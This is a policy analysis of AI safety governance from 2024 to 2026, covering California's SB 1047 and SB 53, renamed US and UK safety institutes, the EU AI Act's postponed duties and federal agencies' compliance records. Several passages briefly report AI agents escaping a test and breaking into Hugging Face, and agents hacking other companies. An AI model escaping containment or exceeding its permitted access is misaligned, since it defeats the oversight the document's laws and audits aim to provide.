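- Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards.
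- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would make developers get approval before they release an advanced model. Like FRONTIER, it relies on independent organizations to do the testing.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. It would also allow limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of it would take 18 months to start, although emergency powers to halt a model would begin almost at once.

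None of the three is law. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer, and the others have none. Obernolte, who led the original FRONTIER Act, is not formally a backer of Trahan's revision, possibly because it drops pre-emption. If so, state laws are safer under the new version partly because it is less likely to pass. For now the state laws stand, and the chance that Congress will override them is lower than it looked in June. Congress could still do so, because pre-emption is one of the few things developers want from it and is therefore an obvious concession to offer in exchange for Republican votes.

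### What a failed bill can still do

Supporters of SB 1047 can argue that the bill influenced later legislation despite its veto. When Newsom vetoed it, he also convened a working group to study frontier models and propose workable guardrails, led by three academics and policy experts, Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes. The group published its final report on 17 June 2025. Three weeks later, Wiener expanded SB 53 and said that the new provisions drew on the group's recommendations. New York then amended its act to resemble SB 53, and Illinois used the same template.

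On 18 September 2026, after the summer's incidents with escaped AI agents, Newsom signed California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). It gave state agencies until 16 November to recommend whether the state should require, among other things, outside evaluators based inside frontier labs, independent checks on companies' safety frameworks and a "kill switch" for frontier models. The bill he had vetoed two years earlier included both audits and a shutdown capability.

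The order puts no duty on any developer, and neither do SB 813 and AB 1405, two laws that Newsom had signed earlier that month. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom issues executive order to accelerate independent oversight* (2026) presents the laws as first-in-the-nation safeguards. They set up a framework for independent verifiers and a registry of AI auditors, but Kuang reported that they don't require companies to use either. The recommendations arrived in November and go further than SB 1047 in places. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) explains that under these proposals the state would set baseline safety standards for all AI companies and could order an emergency shutdown or cap the use of AI to design its own successors. Legislators would have to turn the proposals into law, and Newsom leaves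 office in January 2027.

SB 1047 may deserve some credit for SB 53. The evidence that its veto led to the working group is strong, because Newsom announced the group along with the veto and gave it a task in his veto message. The evidence that the group's work shaped SB 53 is fairly good. Wiener and Newsom have both said that the law built on the group's report, though each had a reason to say so. For Wiener, it made his bill easier for the governor to sign, and for Newsom, it made the veto look constructive. The report did not endorse any specific legislation.

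SB 1047's influence on later policies is less clear. Wiener described SB 53's requirements as writing into law the voluntary commitments that leading developers had already made, including those from an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, four months before the veto. A modest transparency law was therefore achievable without the fight over SB 1047. Newsom's 2026 order also has an obvious separate cause. Its preamble cites attempts to build bioweapons with AI products, agents that hacked other companies, and calls from industry leaders for stricter rules. It doesn't mention SB 1047, but Newsom had little reason to praise a bill he had vetoed. Almost anyone would propose audits and off switches after agents escape from a test. By then Anthropic and OpenAI had both said they would commit to third-party monitoring. In December a White House body called the SI Force, which is unlikely to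 have been following a vetoed California bill, gave frontier developers until the end of the month to hire external safety auditors.

SB 1047 probably influenced New York's RAISE Act. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 used SB 1047's phrase about an unreasonable risk of critical harm and had penalties in the same proportions. Then SB 53 became law, which gave New York's negotiators a weaker model to copy. If SB 1047's supporters count SB 53 among its achievements, they should also count SB 53's part in weakening the New York bill.

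The defeat of SB 1047 was a serious loss compared with Newsom signing it, because its audits would have begun in 2026. But compared with nobody introducing it, the bill probably brought a transparency law forward and left behind some drafted provisions that officials could use later. A funder deciding whether to back another ambitious bill needs the second comparison. The strong bill from the previous section has a 10 percent chance of passing and a benefit of 5 units, which averages 0.5 units. If its defeat raises the chance of a later weak law, worth 0.5 units, from 40 to 60 percent, that adds 0.1 units in the 90 percent of cases where the strong bill fails, and the average rises to 0.59. This gain is too small to justify a campaign that was otherwise a bad bet. The benefits of failure would be a main reason for trying only if the failure led to something much stronger than SB 53, as it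 might through the November recommendations.

### Following provisions instead of bills

Tracking one provision through every bill shows where all this has left AI safety law better than tracking each bill until it is signed. Here is the record for outside audits of frontier developers in state law.

| Date | Event | Audit duty on developers |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | California's legislature passes SB 1047 | Yearly audits from 2026, if signed |
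| September 2024 | Newsom vetoes it | None |
| September 2025 | Newsom signs SB 53 | None |
| July 2026 | Illinois enacts SB 315 | Yearly compliance audits from 2028 |
| September 2026 | Newsom signs SB 813 and AB 1405 | None |
| September 2026 | Newsom orders a study of mandatory audits | None |
| November 2026 | The state recommends mandatory independent testing | None unless legislators act |

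An advocate could report every row except the veto as a win, for a total of six in a little over two years. Together, those six have produced only one audit requirement, which applies in one state and has not yet begun.

A record like this takes little work to keep. For each provision, it needs the wording at introduction, passage and signature, the companies covered, the date they must start to comply, and any later amendment.

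Two funders can agree on the record and still disagree about how good a law is. A funder who thinks outside checks matter most might have assigned 20 percent of SB 1047's expected benefit to published protocols, 40 percent to audits and the bar on release, 15 percent to shutdown, 20 percent to penalties and liability, and 5 percent to whistleblower protection. If SB 53 kept the protocols, the whistleblower protection and a quarter of the value of the penalties, it kept 30 percent of the benefit by this funder's weights. A second funder who shared Mowshowitz's view of the bill might have assigned 60 percent to the protocols and only 15 percent to audits, release and shutdown together, leaving the other weights unchanged, and would get 70 percent. Neither could score SB 53 as a full success, and both would have to lower their figure if a federal law removed one of the surviving provisions.

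## Safety institutes that were renamed or given new tasks

Britain and the United States both announced AI safety institutes in November 2023, around the time of the Bletchley Park summit. Advocates had good reason to count these as milestones, because a testing rule can't work unless someone in government can test models. As of December 2026, neither institute has "safety" in its name, and the American one has been renamed twice.

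Neither government needed its legislature's consent for these changes. A minister or cabinet secretary can rename such a body, rewrite its tasks or replace its head. An institute's creation therefore shows only that the government of the time wanted it, and its name is a poor guide to whether it still does its original job.

### How the US institute became CAISI

The Commerce Department put the US AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a science agency best known for measurement standards. EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*, an unofficial wiki entry, lists the institute's initial budget as $10 million in March 2024. The institute also ran a consortium of outside organizations, which had more than 280 members by the end of 2024 and worked on testing methods.

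Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute, wanted it to reduce the risks of AI models and to work on watermarking, which helps people identify AI-made content. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* describes those aims and mentions talks with allied countries about a level playing field for companies. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to work with the institute on safety evaluations of their major models.

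Much of this work followed from an executive order by President Biden, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Elizabeth Kelly left the next month. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and gave it six duties, listed in the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*.

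Lutnick kept most of the technical work. CAISI would stay in NIST, help write voluntary guidelines and make voluntary agreements with developers. It would also keep testing models for "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

The six duties do not include watermarking or the talks with allies, and they do not use the word "safety". They also omit loss of control, the danger that an AI system acts against the wishes of the people running it. They mention "covert, malicious behavior" only in connection with systems from rival countries. Leaving out loss of control looks more serious now than it may have in June 2025, because a year later OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into Hugging Face.

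The new tasks were mostly about commerce and competition. CAISI became the industry's main point of contact in the federal government and was told to compare American systems with those of adversaries. It also had to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". This is an awkward task for a testing body, because its staff may have to defend a company's interests abroad while looking for faults in its models.

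### A third name

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an executive order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). CAISI then became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Its six duties hardly changed. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists them in almost the same words as the June 2025 list, with "SI" in place of "AI".

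By then the centre had lost two directors in a few months, which a comparison of the two lists alone would not show. The government hired the first in April 2026 and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head, according to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026).

The centre's independence was also in doubt. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, cites two former officials who said the centre's leaders had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared the White House could alter or mute findings to suit the industry. Others thought being closer to the president might bring the centre more prominence and money.

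The same report says the centre has stopped publishing its research. In August, members of Congress began asking why its reports on the safety of particular AI systems had stopped appearing. However, NIST has since invited comments, until 22 February 2027, on a CAISSI draft about how to measure the extra help that an AI system gives its users. It has also issued practices for handling incidents during the training and testing of models. Both documents use the new terminology, so they must date from after the September order. The centre is therefore still publishing guidance on method, but its results for particular models are missing.

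The guidance on incidents is another reason not to rely too heavily on the centre's six written duties. None of them mentions agents that escape during a test, yet the centre's staff wrote about such incidents within months of the first well-known case.

NIST also renamed the consortium in May 2026 and gave it a focus on "AI innovation and adoption". The consortium's six task groups all work on measurement and evaluation, though an advocate might read the new focus as a retreat. The international network of safety institutes has also dropped "safety" from its name and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science.

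### From "Safety" to "Security" in Britain

Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. He said it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. A new team on criminal misuse would work with the Home Office, the interior ministry.

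Whether the change was a loss depends on which harms a funder cares about. Funders concerned about discriminatory algorithms lost a public body that might have studied them, while those concerned about mass-casualty attacks lost very little. The latter may have gained if staff moved from studying discrimination to studying attacks.

The AI Security Institute still researches more than security. It describes its aim as making advanced AI "safe, secure and beneficial", and its featured work includes large experiments on how chatbots persuade people, published in the journal *Science*. Another study measured how far open-weight models (those whose files anyone can download) trail the best closed ones at hacking. The gap was 4 to 7 months for two recent Chinese models, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The institute's first trends report, in December 2025, drew on tests of more than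 30 advanced models.

The UK institute's budget is also much larger than that of its American counterpart, CAISI. ABC News reports that CAISI's $10 million a year is about one-eighth of the British figure, which implies roughly $80 million. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that the UK institute has attracted strong technical staff although it pays less than the private sector, and that its pre-release tests have identified dozens of vulnerabilities. The institute has also outlasted the Conservative government that founded it. The latest prime minister its directors have written to is Labour's Andy Burnham, in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026).

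The UK institute has no legal power to make a developer hand over a model, so it depends on goodwill. Cavanaugh and Camilleri recount that in September 2026 the White House asked the leading American developers to keep new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Access resumed after 17 days.

If a developer gives outside testers two weeks with a model before release, a 17-day gap is long enough for them to miss the model altogether. The IT Pro journalist Kelly (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the White House request led Anthropic to decline to submit a model for the second time within a month.

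During those 17 days, the UK institute could not do its most important work because a foreign government had asked private companies not to cooperate. The institute's name, budget and remit stayed the same, so a record of British policy decisions would not have shown any change.

### Retreat or continuity

Lutnick gave the best quotation for those who see the American renaming as a retreat. In June 2025, after complaining of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security", he said, "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards." This was an odd description of the old institute, whose standards had been voluntary and had limited nobody, but it made fairly clear what the new administration wanted from the centre.

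Americans for Responsible Innovation, the advocacy group that later criticized SB 53's lack of verification, took the opposite view that week. Its president, Brad Carson, welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" and saw it as a sign of bipartisan support for monitoring AI's risks, according to MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. He added that lawmakers now had to give CAISI enough resources and authority. An advocate who hopes to influence an administration has reason to describe its decisions favorably, but the argument is a serious one. If Trump's officials were going to close anything that looked like Biden's, a new name may have been necessary to keep the staff.

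Renaming a safety institute is weak evidence about whether its work will survive, because an administration might do it whether it plans to end that work or keep it. Suppose that an administration planning to end the work would rename the institute 80 percent of the time, and one planning to keep it would do so 60 percent of the time, to mark the institute as its own. The likelihood ratio is then 60 over 80, or 0.75, so someone who began with even odds that the work would survive should lower that chance from 50 to 43 percent. These percentages are invented, but it is hard to think of realistic ones that would make the name very informative.

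The American centre's record before and after the first renaming is better evidence.

| Measure | Before June 2025 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget | $10 million | $10 million |
| Permanent director | Elizabeth Kelly, until February 2025 | None since July 2026 |
| Developers with testing agreements | OpenAI and Anthropic | Those two plus Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI |
| Power to demand a model | None | None |
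| Examples of published model tests | OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both with the UK institute | China's DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 |

The growth in agreements is the best evidence for continuity, because an administration that wanted testing to decline would be unlikely to have sought agreements with three more companies. The new agreements cover testing both before and after release, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The government also renegotiated the earlier agreements to fit Lutnick's directives.

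The renamed centre's work has also changed at least one product. In September 2025 OpenAI wrote that CAISI's staff had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a version of its chatbot that can operate a computer. An attacker who combined them with another technique could have taken over a user's session. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. The company has some interest in making its cooperation with government sound productive, but a specific flaw and its repair are far better evidence than a signed agreement.

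The budget doesn't strongly support either reading. It has stayed at $10 million, but the number of developers with agreements has grown from two to five. Even if the centre spent its whole budget on them, it would have $2 million for each, down from $5 million. It also has more models to test, and they can do more. At an assumed cost of $250,000 a person, $10 million pays for 40 people and leaves nothing for computing. The renaming didn't cause the gap with Britain, since the American institute began with the same $10 million.

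The published tests better support those who see a retreat. The centre can test DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 without permission because both are open-weight models. Its agreements matter for unreleased American models, but the public can no longer see what the testers find in those models.

The rules for the tests are also unpublished. The White House finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had not released it when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. A nonprofit, the Protect Democracy Project, sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government in September. But The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration then declined to hand over key documents.

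Nobody should publish the details of how a model could help make a pathogen, and developers may be more open with testers who keep their secrets. But the government could publish how many models were tested, how long the testers had and whether the developers changed anything, without revealing any method of attack.

Whether the institute "survived" should be judged separately for each of its functions, not with a single verdict. In the invented example, the chance that its work had survived stood at 43 percent. If new testing agreements are four times as likely when the work has survived, that chance rises to 75 percent. If silence about results is three times as likely when it has not, the chance falls back to 50 percent, where the example started. But that figure combines evidence about two different functions. The agreements suggest that the centre still tests models for the government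 and the developers, while the silence suggests that it has largely stopped telling the public what it finds about American models. A funder who cares mainly about private fixes before release should be fairly encouraged, but one who hoped that published findings would inform voters and legislators should not.

It is better to check each function separately and record when the institute last performed it. Testing before release requires four dates: when the testers last received an unreleased model, when they last completed a test, when they last reported a serious problem, and when a developer last fixed such a problem or delayed a release because of it. A function with no recent date has probably lapsed, even if the institute's website still lists it. The record should also include any refusal to provide a model, such as the two by Anthropic in September 2026, because a count of completed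 tests leaves out models the testers never saw.

By this method, the UK institute counted as working in November 2026, having regained its access the month before. For the American centre, CAISI, the only publicly recorded date for the last of the four steps is in 2025. The White House wanted US agencies to review new models before the British did, which suggests that someone in the American government was testing them in 2026, though not necessarily CAISI.

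### What a statute would protect

Both institutes were created by executive decision. CAISI is an office that the commerce secretary can reorganize, and the UK institute is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, with no separate legal existence. In 2023, this let governments set up the institutes in months, hire people quickly and change direction as the technology changed, while a bill might have spent years in committee.

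The disadvantage is that the next officeholder can reverse the decision just as quickly. If a statute creates a body and lists its duties, an administration that dislikes those duties has to persuade the legislature to change the law, or neglect them and risk a lawsuit. A statute can also grant powers that no minister can confer alone, such as the power to demand a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that Britain would need legislation to end its institute's reliance on goodwill. The EU's AI Office, by contrast, gets its powers over developers from the AI Act.

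The Associated Press compares CAISSI with the US agency that crash-tests cars, which publishes its data and sets national safety standards. That agency has statutory authority, and it can buy the cars it tests from a dealer. A body that tests AI models before release cannot buy them, so it depends more on legal powers than the car agency does, but so far it has fewer such powers.

Even so, a statute protects a body's existence better than its work. Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment by law in 1972 to advise its members on science, and stopped funding it in 1995. It never repealed the law, so the office still legally exists. A president can also leave a statutory body without a permanent head, as has happened at CAISI, which has no statute.

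The House science committee voted unanimously in June 2026 to advance a bill that would write the centre into law. The bill, sponsored by Jay Obernolte, would also rename it again, to the Center for AI Security and Innovation, and authorize $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. An authorization only permits spending, and Congress decides each year how much to provide. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Obernolte himself called $20 million "insufficient" for the centre's responsibilities. He proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, which would have exceeded the British budget, and another to remove a cap on how many "critical technical experts" the centre could hire. He withdrew both, and the two issues were to be taken up when the bill was ready for the House floor.

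A unanimous vote is decent evidence for Carson's view that the centre's work has bipartisan support. The new name may have helped, since Republicans might not have voted to make a Biden-era "safety institute" permanent. OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give the centre more funding and support. But a cap on experts could limit the testing more than any change of name has, and even a sympathetic commerce secretary couldn't lift a cap set by statute. An advocate tracking the bill should follow the budget and the cap as closely as the vote. Until such a bill becomes law, the commerce secretary decides the centre's future.

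## Late, postponed and revoked implementation

The EU's AI Act is a statute, so no single official can rewrite its duties as the US commerce secretary rewrote CAISI's. But it required nothing of companies when it entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its duties begin in stages over several years, and in July 2026 the EU's legislators postponed some of the largest less than a week before they were due to start.

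### The EU timetable

The Act bans a few uses of AI and sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems, a legal category that has little to do with catastrophes. Some high-risk systems are stand-alone, such as software used in hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. Others are part of products that already have safety rules, such as medical devices and toys. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, and gives developers of the largest ones extra duties concerning "systemic risk".

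*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026 and changed the timetable. The last column of the table shows the number of months from the Act's entry into force to the current start date.

| Duties | Original start | Current start | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bans on certain uses | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged | 6 |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged | 12 |
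| Telling people they are dealing with AI, labelling deepfakes | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged | 24 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-made content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 | 28 |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 40 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 48 |

The amendment did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) says it would be a mistake to see the amendment as "a broad pause on AI regulation in Europe". The delay matters fairly little to a funder worried about catastrophes, because the postponed rules mostly concern discrimination and ordinary product safety, although they also cover AI in critical infrastructure. The EU's powers to enforce the model duties were not due to begin until August 2026,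 so those duties had a longer implementation lag than the table suggests.

The amendment also added two bans, due to apply from 2 December 2026, on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. It weakened one duty already in force. Since February 2025, companies had been required to ensure that their staff understood AI. They now have to take measures that support such understanding, with no particular level required. The unofficial guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* says that nothing already in force was rolled back, which is right except for this change.

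### Why the EU postponed its high-risk rules

The Act's requirements for high-risk systems are broad, and European standards bodies were supposed to turn them into technical specifications. A company that follows an official standard can presume that it complies with the matching part of the Act. Without a standard, the company has to work out what the Act requires, and the regulator may disagree.

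The standards were late, and many national governments were late in naming regulators and setting up the system for certifying products. The amendment's preamble gives both delays as reasons for the postponement and warns that costs would have risen significantly under the original date. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) also lists the technical standards as a major difficulty that helped drive the extension.

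The European Commission, the EU's executive, first proposed linking the start date to the readiness of this supporting material. Legislators chose fixed dates instead, as A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains. A date linked to readiness could have come sooner if the standards bodies had worked quickly, but companies would have found it hard to plan for.

There is a good case for the delay. In August 2026 companies would have had to prove that they met requirements nobody had yet spelled out, and some countries had no regulator to assess the proof. National authorities might have interpreted the same duty differently. Large companies could have paid lawyers to produce defensible documentation, while small ones might have given up or ignored the law. Much of the compliance would probably have been symbolic, producing a lot of documents without making many systems safer.

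The case against postponement starts with the people these systems judge. A rule that takes effect in December 2027 doesn't help someone whom a biased hiring tool rejected earlier that year. The preamble describes the amendment's aim as easing compliance "without reducing the level of protection". That may be true of the rules once they apply, but it can't be true of the 16 months before that.

The delay also exempts more systems from the rules. The Act exempts a high-risk system already on the market at the start date, including copies sold later, unless its design changes significantly afterwards. A company that first sells a hiring tool in November 2027 can keep selling it to new customers in 2029 without meeting the requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Under the original timetable, only tools launched before August 2026 would have been exempt. Software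 makers redesign their products often, so many will lose the exemption, but it gives them a reason to delay a redesign. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

Finally, postponing a deadline rewards lateness. Officials and standards bodies missed their dates and got more time, while companies that had prepared for August 2026 gained nothing by spending money early. Some of those companies may wait longer before preparing for December 2027. Legislators may also repeal a law after postponing it, as they did in Colorado.

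Two earlier deadlines will show whether the new timetable is on track. The Commission must publish guidelines on how the Act fits with product safety law by 1 August 2027, and guidance on monitoring high-risk systems after sale by 2 September 2027, three months before the stand-alone duties begin. For the other supporting measures, the preamble gives no date, only the phrase "in due time". If the Commission misses the two fixed deadlines, a second postponement becomes much more likely.

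### Forty-five requirements in Washington

Even after a duty takes effect, the people and government agencies bound by it may not carry it out. *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (Lawrence, Cui and Ho, 2023), first released in December 2022, examined whether US federal agencies had carried out their duties under two executive orders on AI, from 2019 and 2020, and the AI in Government Act of 2020.

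The researchers read the three texts line by line and listed every instruction to a federal body, such as "shall publish" or "shall review", which gave them 45 requirements. In October and November 2022 they searched public sources for evidence that officials had carried out each one, giving the agencies the benefit of the doubt where the wording was ambiguous. They could verify the implementation of fewer than 40 percent of the requirements.

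Officials had implemented about 27 percent of the requirements and had failed to meet seven (16 percent) by the deadline. The researchers could find no proof either way for the other 26 (58 percent). The true rate was therefore between 27 percent, if officials had carried out none of the 26, and 84 percent, if they had carried out all of them. We can't tell from this range whether the government did most of what it had to do.

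Whether missing evidence points to failure depends on the requirement. If an order requires an agency to "consider" AI in its research plans, the agency may well have done so and left no public trace. If the order requires it to publish a document by a certain date and nobody can find it, the agency has almost certainly failed. Some of the clearest failures involved a statute, the AI in Government Act. Agencies missed all four of its deadlines, a worse record than for the dated tasks in the two executive orders.

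One of those orders told agencies with regulatory powers to publish a plan for regulating AI. Neither the order nor the official guidance named the agencies, and a member of the responsible committee did not answer the researchers' request for a list. The researchers settled on 41 likely agencies and found plans from five, 18 months after the deadline. A count of published plans would give equal credit to the Department of Energy, which wrote "None" in every section, and the Department of Health and Human Services, which identified 11 statutes that let it regulate AI and four regulatory actions it planned to take.

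The other order required agencies to list their uses of AI, and 168 of 220 agencies had no list. Not all of them were necessarily violating the order, because it didn't make clear whether an agency that used no AI had to publish an empty list. However, nearly half of the agencies that demonstrably used machine learning had not published a list.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, could question officials directly and so check some of the work that the Stanford researchers had been unable to verify. GAO reported in *Agencies Have Begun Implementation but Need to Complete Key Requirements* (2023) that ten of 23 civilian agencies had met all the AI requirements specific to them, 12 had met some and one was exempt. This suggests that some of the unverified work had been done, but not all of it. Of the 20 agencies that had listed any uses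 of AI, 15 had given incomplete or inaccurate information.

The AI in Government Act required the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which directs agencies on behalf of the president, to issue guidance on AI by October 2021. In May 2024 GAO judged that OMB had met most of this requirement, though it still hadn't given agencies the template the Act called for. By July 2025 agencies had implemented four of the 35 recommendations from GAO's 2023 audit, according to GAO's *Federal Efforts Guided by Requirements and Advisory Groups* (2025).

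### An order that agencies carried out and a president revoked

Agencies quickly began to carry out Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. The order had 150 requirements, by the count in Stanford HAI's *By the Numbers*. GAO's *Agencies Are Implementing Management and Personnel Requirements* (2024) reports that agencies had fully implemented all 13 of the management and staffing requirements GAO checked, which were due by March 2024.

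The White House went further and claimed that agencies had met every deadline. *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (Wang, Suzgun and colleagues, 2025) points out that outsiders had more trouble confirming this. The 13 requirements that GAO checked were less than a tenth of the total, and several involved setting up a council or issuing a document, which is easier than changing how an agency works.

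Still, compliance improved. Under the order, OMB told agencies to publish plans for managing their own use of AI. Wang and colleagues found that 86 percent of large agencies had published a plan or a statement that they didn't use AI, compared with 12 percent for the plans required under the 2019 order. The duty was clearer than in 2019, and OMB also told agencies to publish their lists of AI uses at a standard web address, so anyone could check whether a list existed.

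Of the 42 agencies that filed a plan, only 14 described safeguards for generative AI (systems that produce text or images), and only nine explained how they would put those safeguards into practice. Most agencies had added the role of chief AI officer to an existing official's job. About two thirds had requested no money specifically for AI in their 2025 budgets.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it. Several of its products outlived it:

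- Agencies must still have a chief AI officer.
- OMB replaced its two Biden-era memoranda on using and buying AI in April 2025, but the new versions still require agencies to have policies on generative AI.
- Agencies must still list their uses of AI every year, partly because Congress had put that duty into a statute in 2022.
- Agencies published new AI plans in 2025, and FedScoop found that some were more candid than before. The Department of Transportation, which had named no specific barriers the previous year, now listed access to computing tools and a lack of usable data.
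- The US safety institute continued under other names.

Most of this concerns the government's own use of AI. The order had also required companies to report safety test results for their largest models to the government, but that duty lapsed when Trump revoked the order. For a funder worried about frontier models, the reporting duty was probably the most valuable part. Someone who scored the order in late 2024 by the share of tasks finished on time would have given it a very high mark, though the reporting duty lapsed a few weeks later.

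### What a delay costs

The cost of a delay depends on how much of the danger comes before the rule applies. Let r(t) be the risk per year at time t after enactment, T the number of years that matter and L the implementation lag. The share of the total risk that falls before the rule applies is:

share missed = ∫₀ᴸ r(t) dt ÷ ∫₀ᵀ r(t) dt

If the rule cuts risk by a fraction e once it applies, it cuts total risk by e × (1 − share missed). This assumes the yearly risks are small enough to add together.

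If a rule halves risk while it applies but takes effect three years into a ten-year period, its effect on the ten-year total depends on when the risk occurs. If the risk is the same every year, 30 percent of it comes before the rule takes effect, so the rule cuts the total by 35 percent instead of the 50 percent it would have cut without the delay. If the risk would halve every two years even without the rule, the first three years hold 67 percent of the total, and the rule cuts the total by only 17 percent.

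The table gives the share missed for several timetables. The lags of 24 and 40 months match the EU's stand-alone high-risk rules before and after the postponement. The last row roughly models Executive Order 14110, and does so generously, because agencies needed months to carry out the order's tasks.

| Timetable | Constant risk | Risk halves every two years | Risk doubles every two years |
|---|---|---|---|
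| Starts after 24 months | 20% | 52% | 3% |
| Starts after 36 months | 30% | 67% | 6% |
| Starts after 40 months | 33% | 71% | 7% |
| Starts at once, revoked after 15 months | 88% | 64% | 98% |

If risk is constant or rising, revoking a rule early is far worse than starting it late. But if most of the danger comes early, the revoked rule leaves slightly less of it uncovered than a permanent rule that starts three years late. Funders who expect the worst danger within a few years should therefore care more about speed and less about whether a policy will survive the next election.

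The table leaves out early compliance and exemptions for existing systems, which can both considerably change the share of risk that a late rule misses. If companies achieve half of the rule's effect during a three-year lag, the share missed under constant risk falls from 30 to 15 percent. Exemptions raise it. If systems that carry a quarter of the risk stay exempt for the remaining seven years, the rule misses 30 percent plus a quarter of the other 70, or 47.5 percent.

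The EU argues that waiting for standards will produce better rules, and the same arithmetic shows how much better they would have to be to justify the delay. If risk is constant, moving the start from 24 to 40 months is worthwhile if it makes the rule at least 20 percent more effective, for example if the rule cuts risk by 12 percent instead of 10. The required improvement falls to about 4 percent if the risk doubles every two years and rises to 65 percent if it halves every two years.

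Biased hiring software probably does a fairly steady amount of harm each year, and finished standards could plausibly make the rules against it a fifth more effective. The postponement may therefore prove reasonable for such systems, provided the standards arrive. A similar delay to the duties on general-purpose models would be much harder to defend if the greatest danger from those models is likely to come in the next few years.

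## California's SB 53 and its first serious test

California's SB 53 took effect without the delays that held up the EU's high-risk rules. Governor Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, its duties began on 1 January 2026, and nobody has postponed or repealed them. The law was in force when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, making it one of the few AI safety laws to be tested by a real incident so early.

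### What the law requires

SB 53 applies to frontier developers, which it defines as companies that train general-purpose models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A frontier developer with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year counts as "large" and has extra duties. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers* (2025) identifies four main duties.

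| Duty | Who must do it | Who receives the document |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | Large developers | The public |
| Publish a report with each new model | All frontier developers | The public |
| Summarize any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Large developers | The state's emergency office |
| Report critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | The state's emergency office |

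The safety framework is the company's own plan for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks. The law lets the company decide most of what goes in the plan, but once the company publishes the plan, it must follow it and must not mislead the public about whether it is doing so.

SB 53 defines a risk as catastrophic if a model could contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also cause the harm in one of a few ways, which *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) lists as helping to create chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, carrying out serious cyberattacks autonomously, and evading human control. An AI cyberattack that did $900 million of damage and injured nobody would not meet the definition.

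Incident reports go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which is better known for handling wildfires and earthquakes. A company must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Arnold and Llerena describe the report as little more than a date and a brief summary.

The summaries of internal risk could give the state information about models that the public has never seen. Developers must submit them every three months "or pursuant to another reasonable schedule" of their choosing, according to the law's text on Cal OES's reporting page, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. That text sets no standard for how thorough the underlying assessment must be.

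SB 53 also protects some whistleblowers. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. The final text covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who maintains ordinary servers and notices that an agent has escaped from a test might not qualify.

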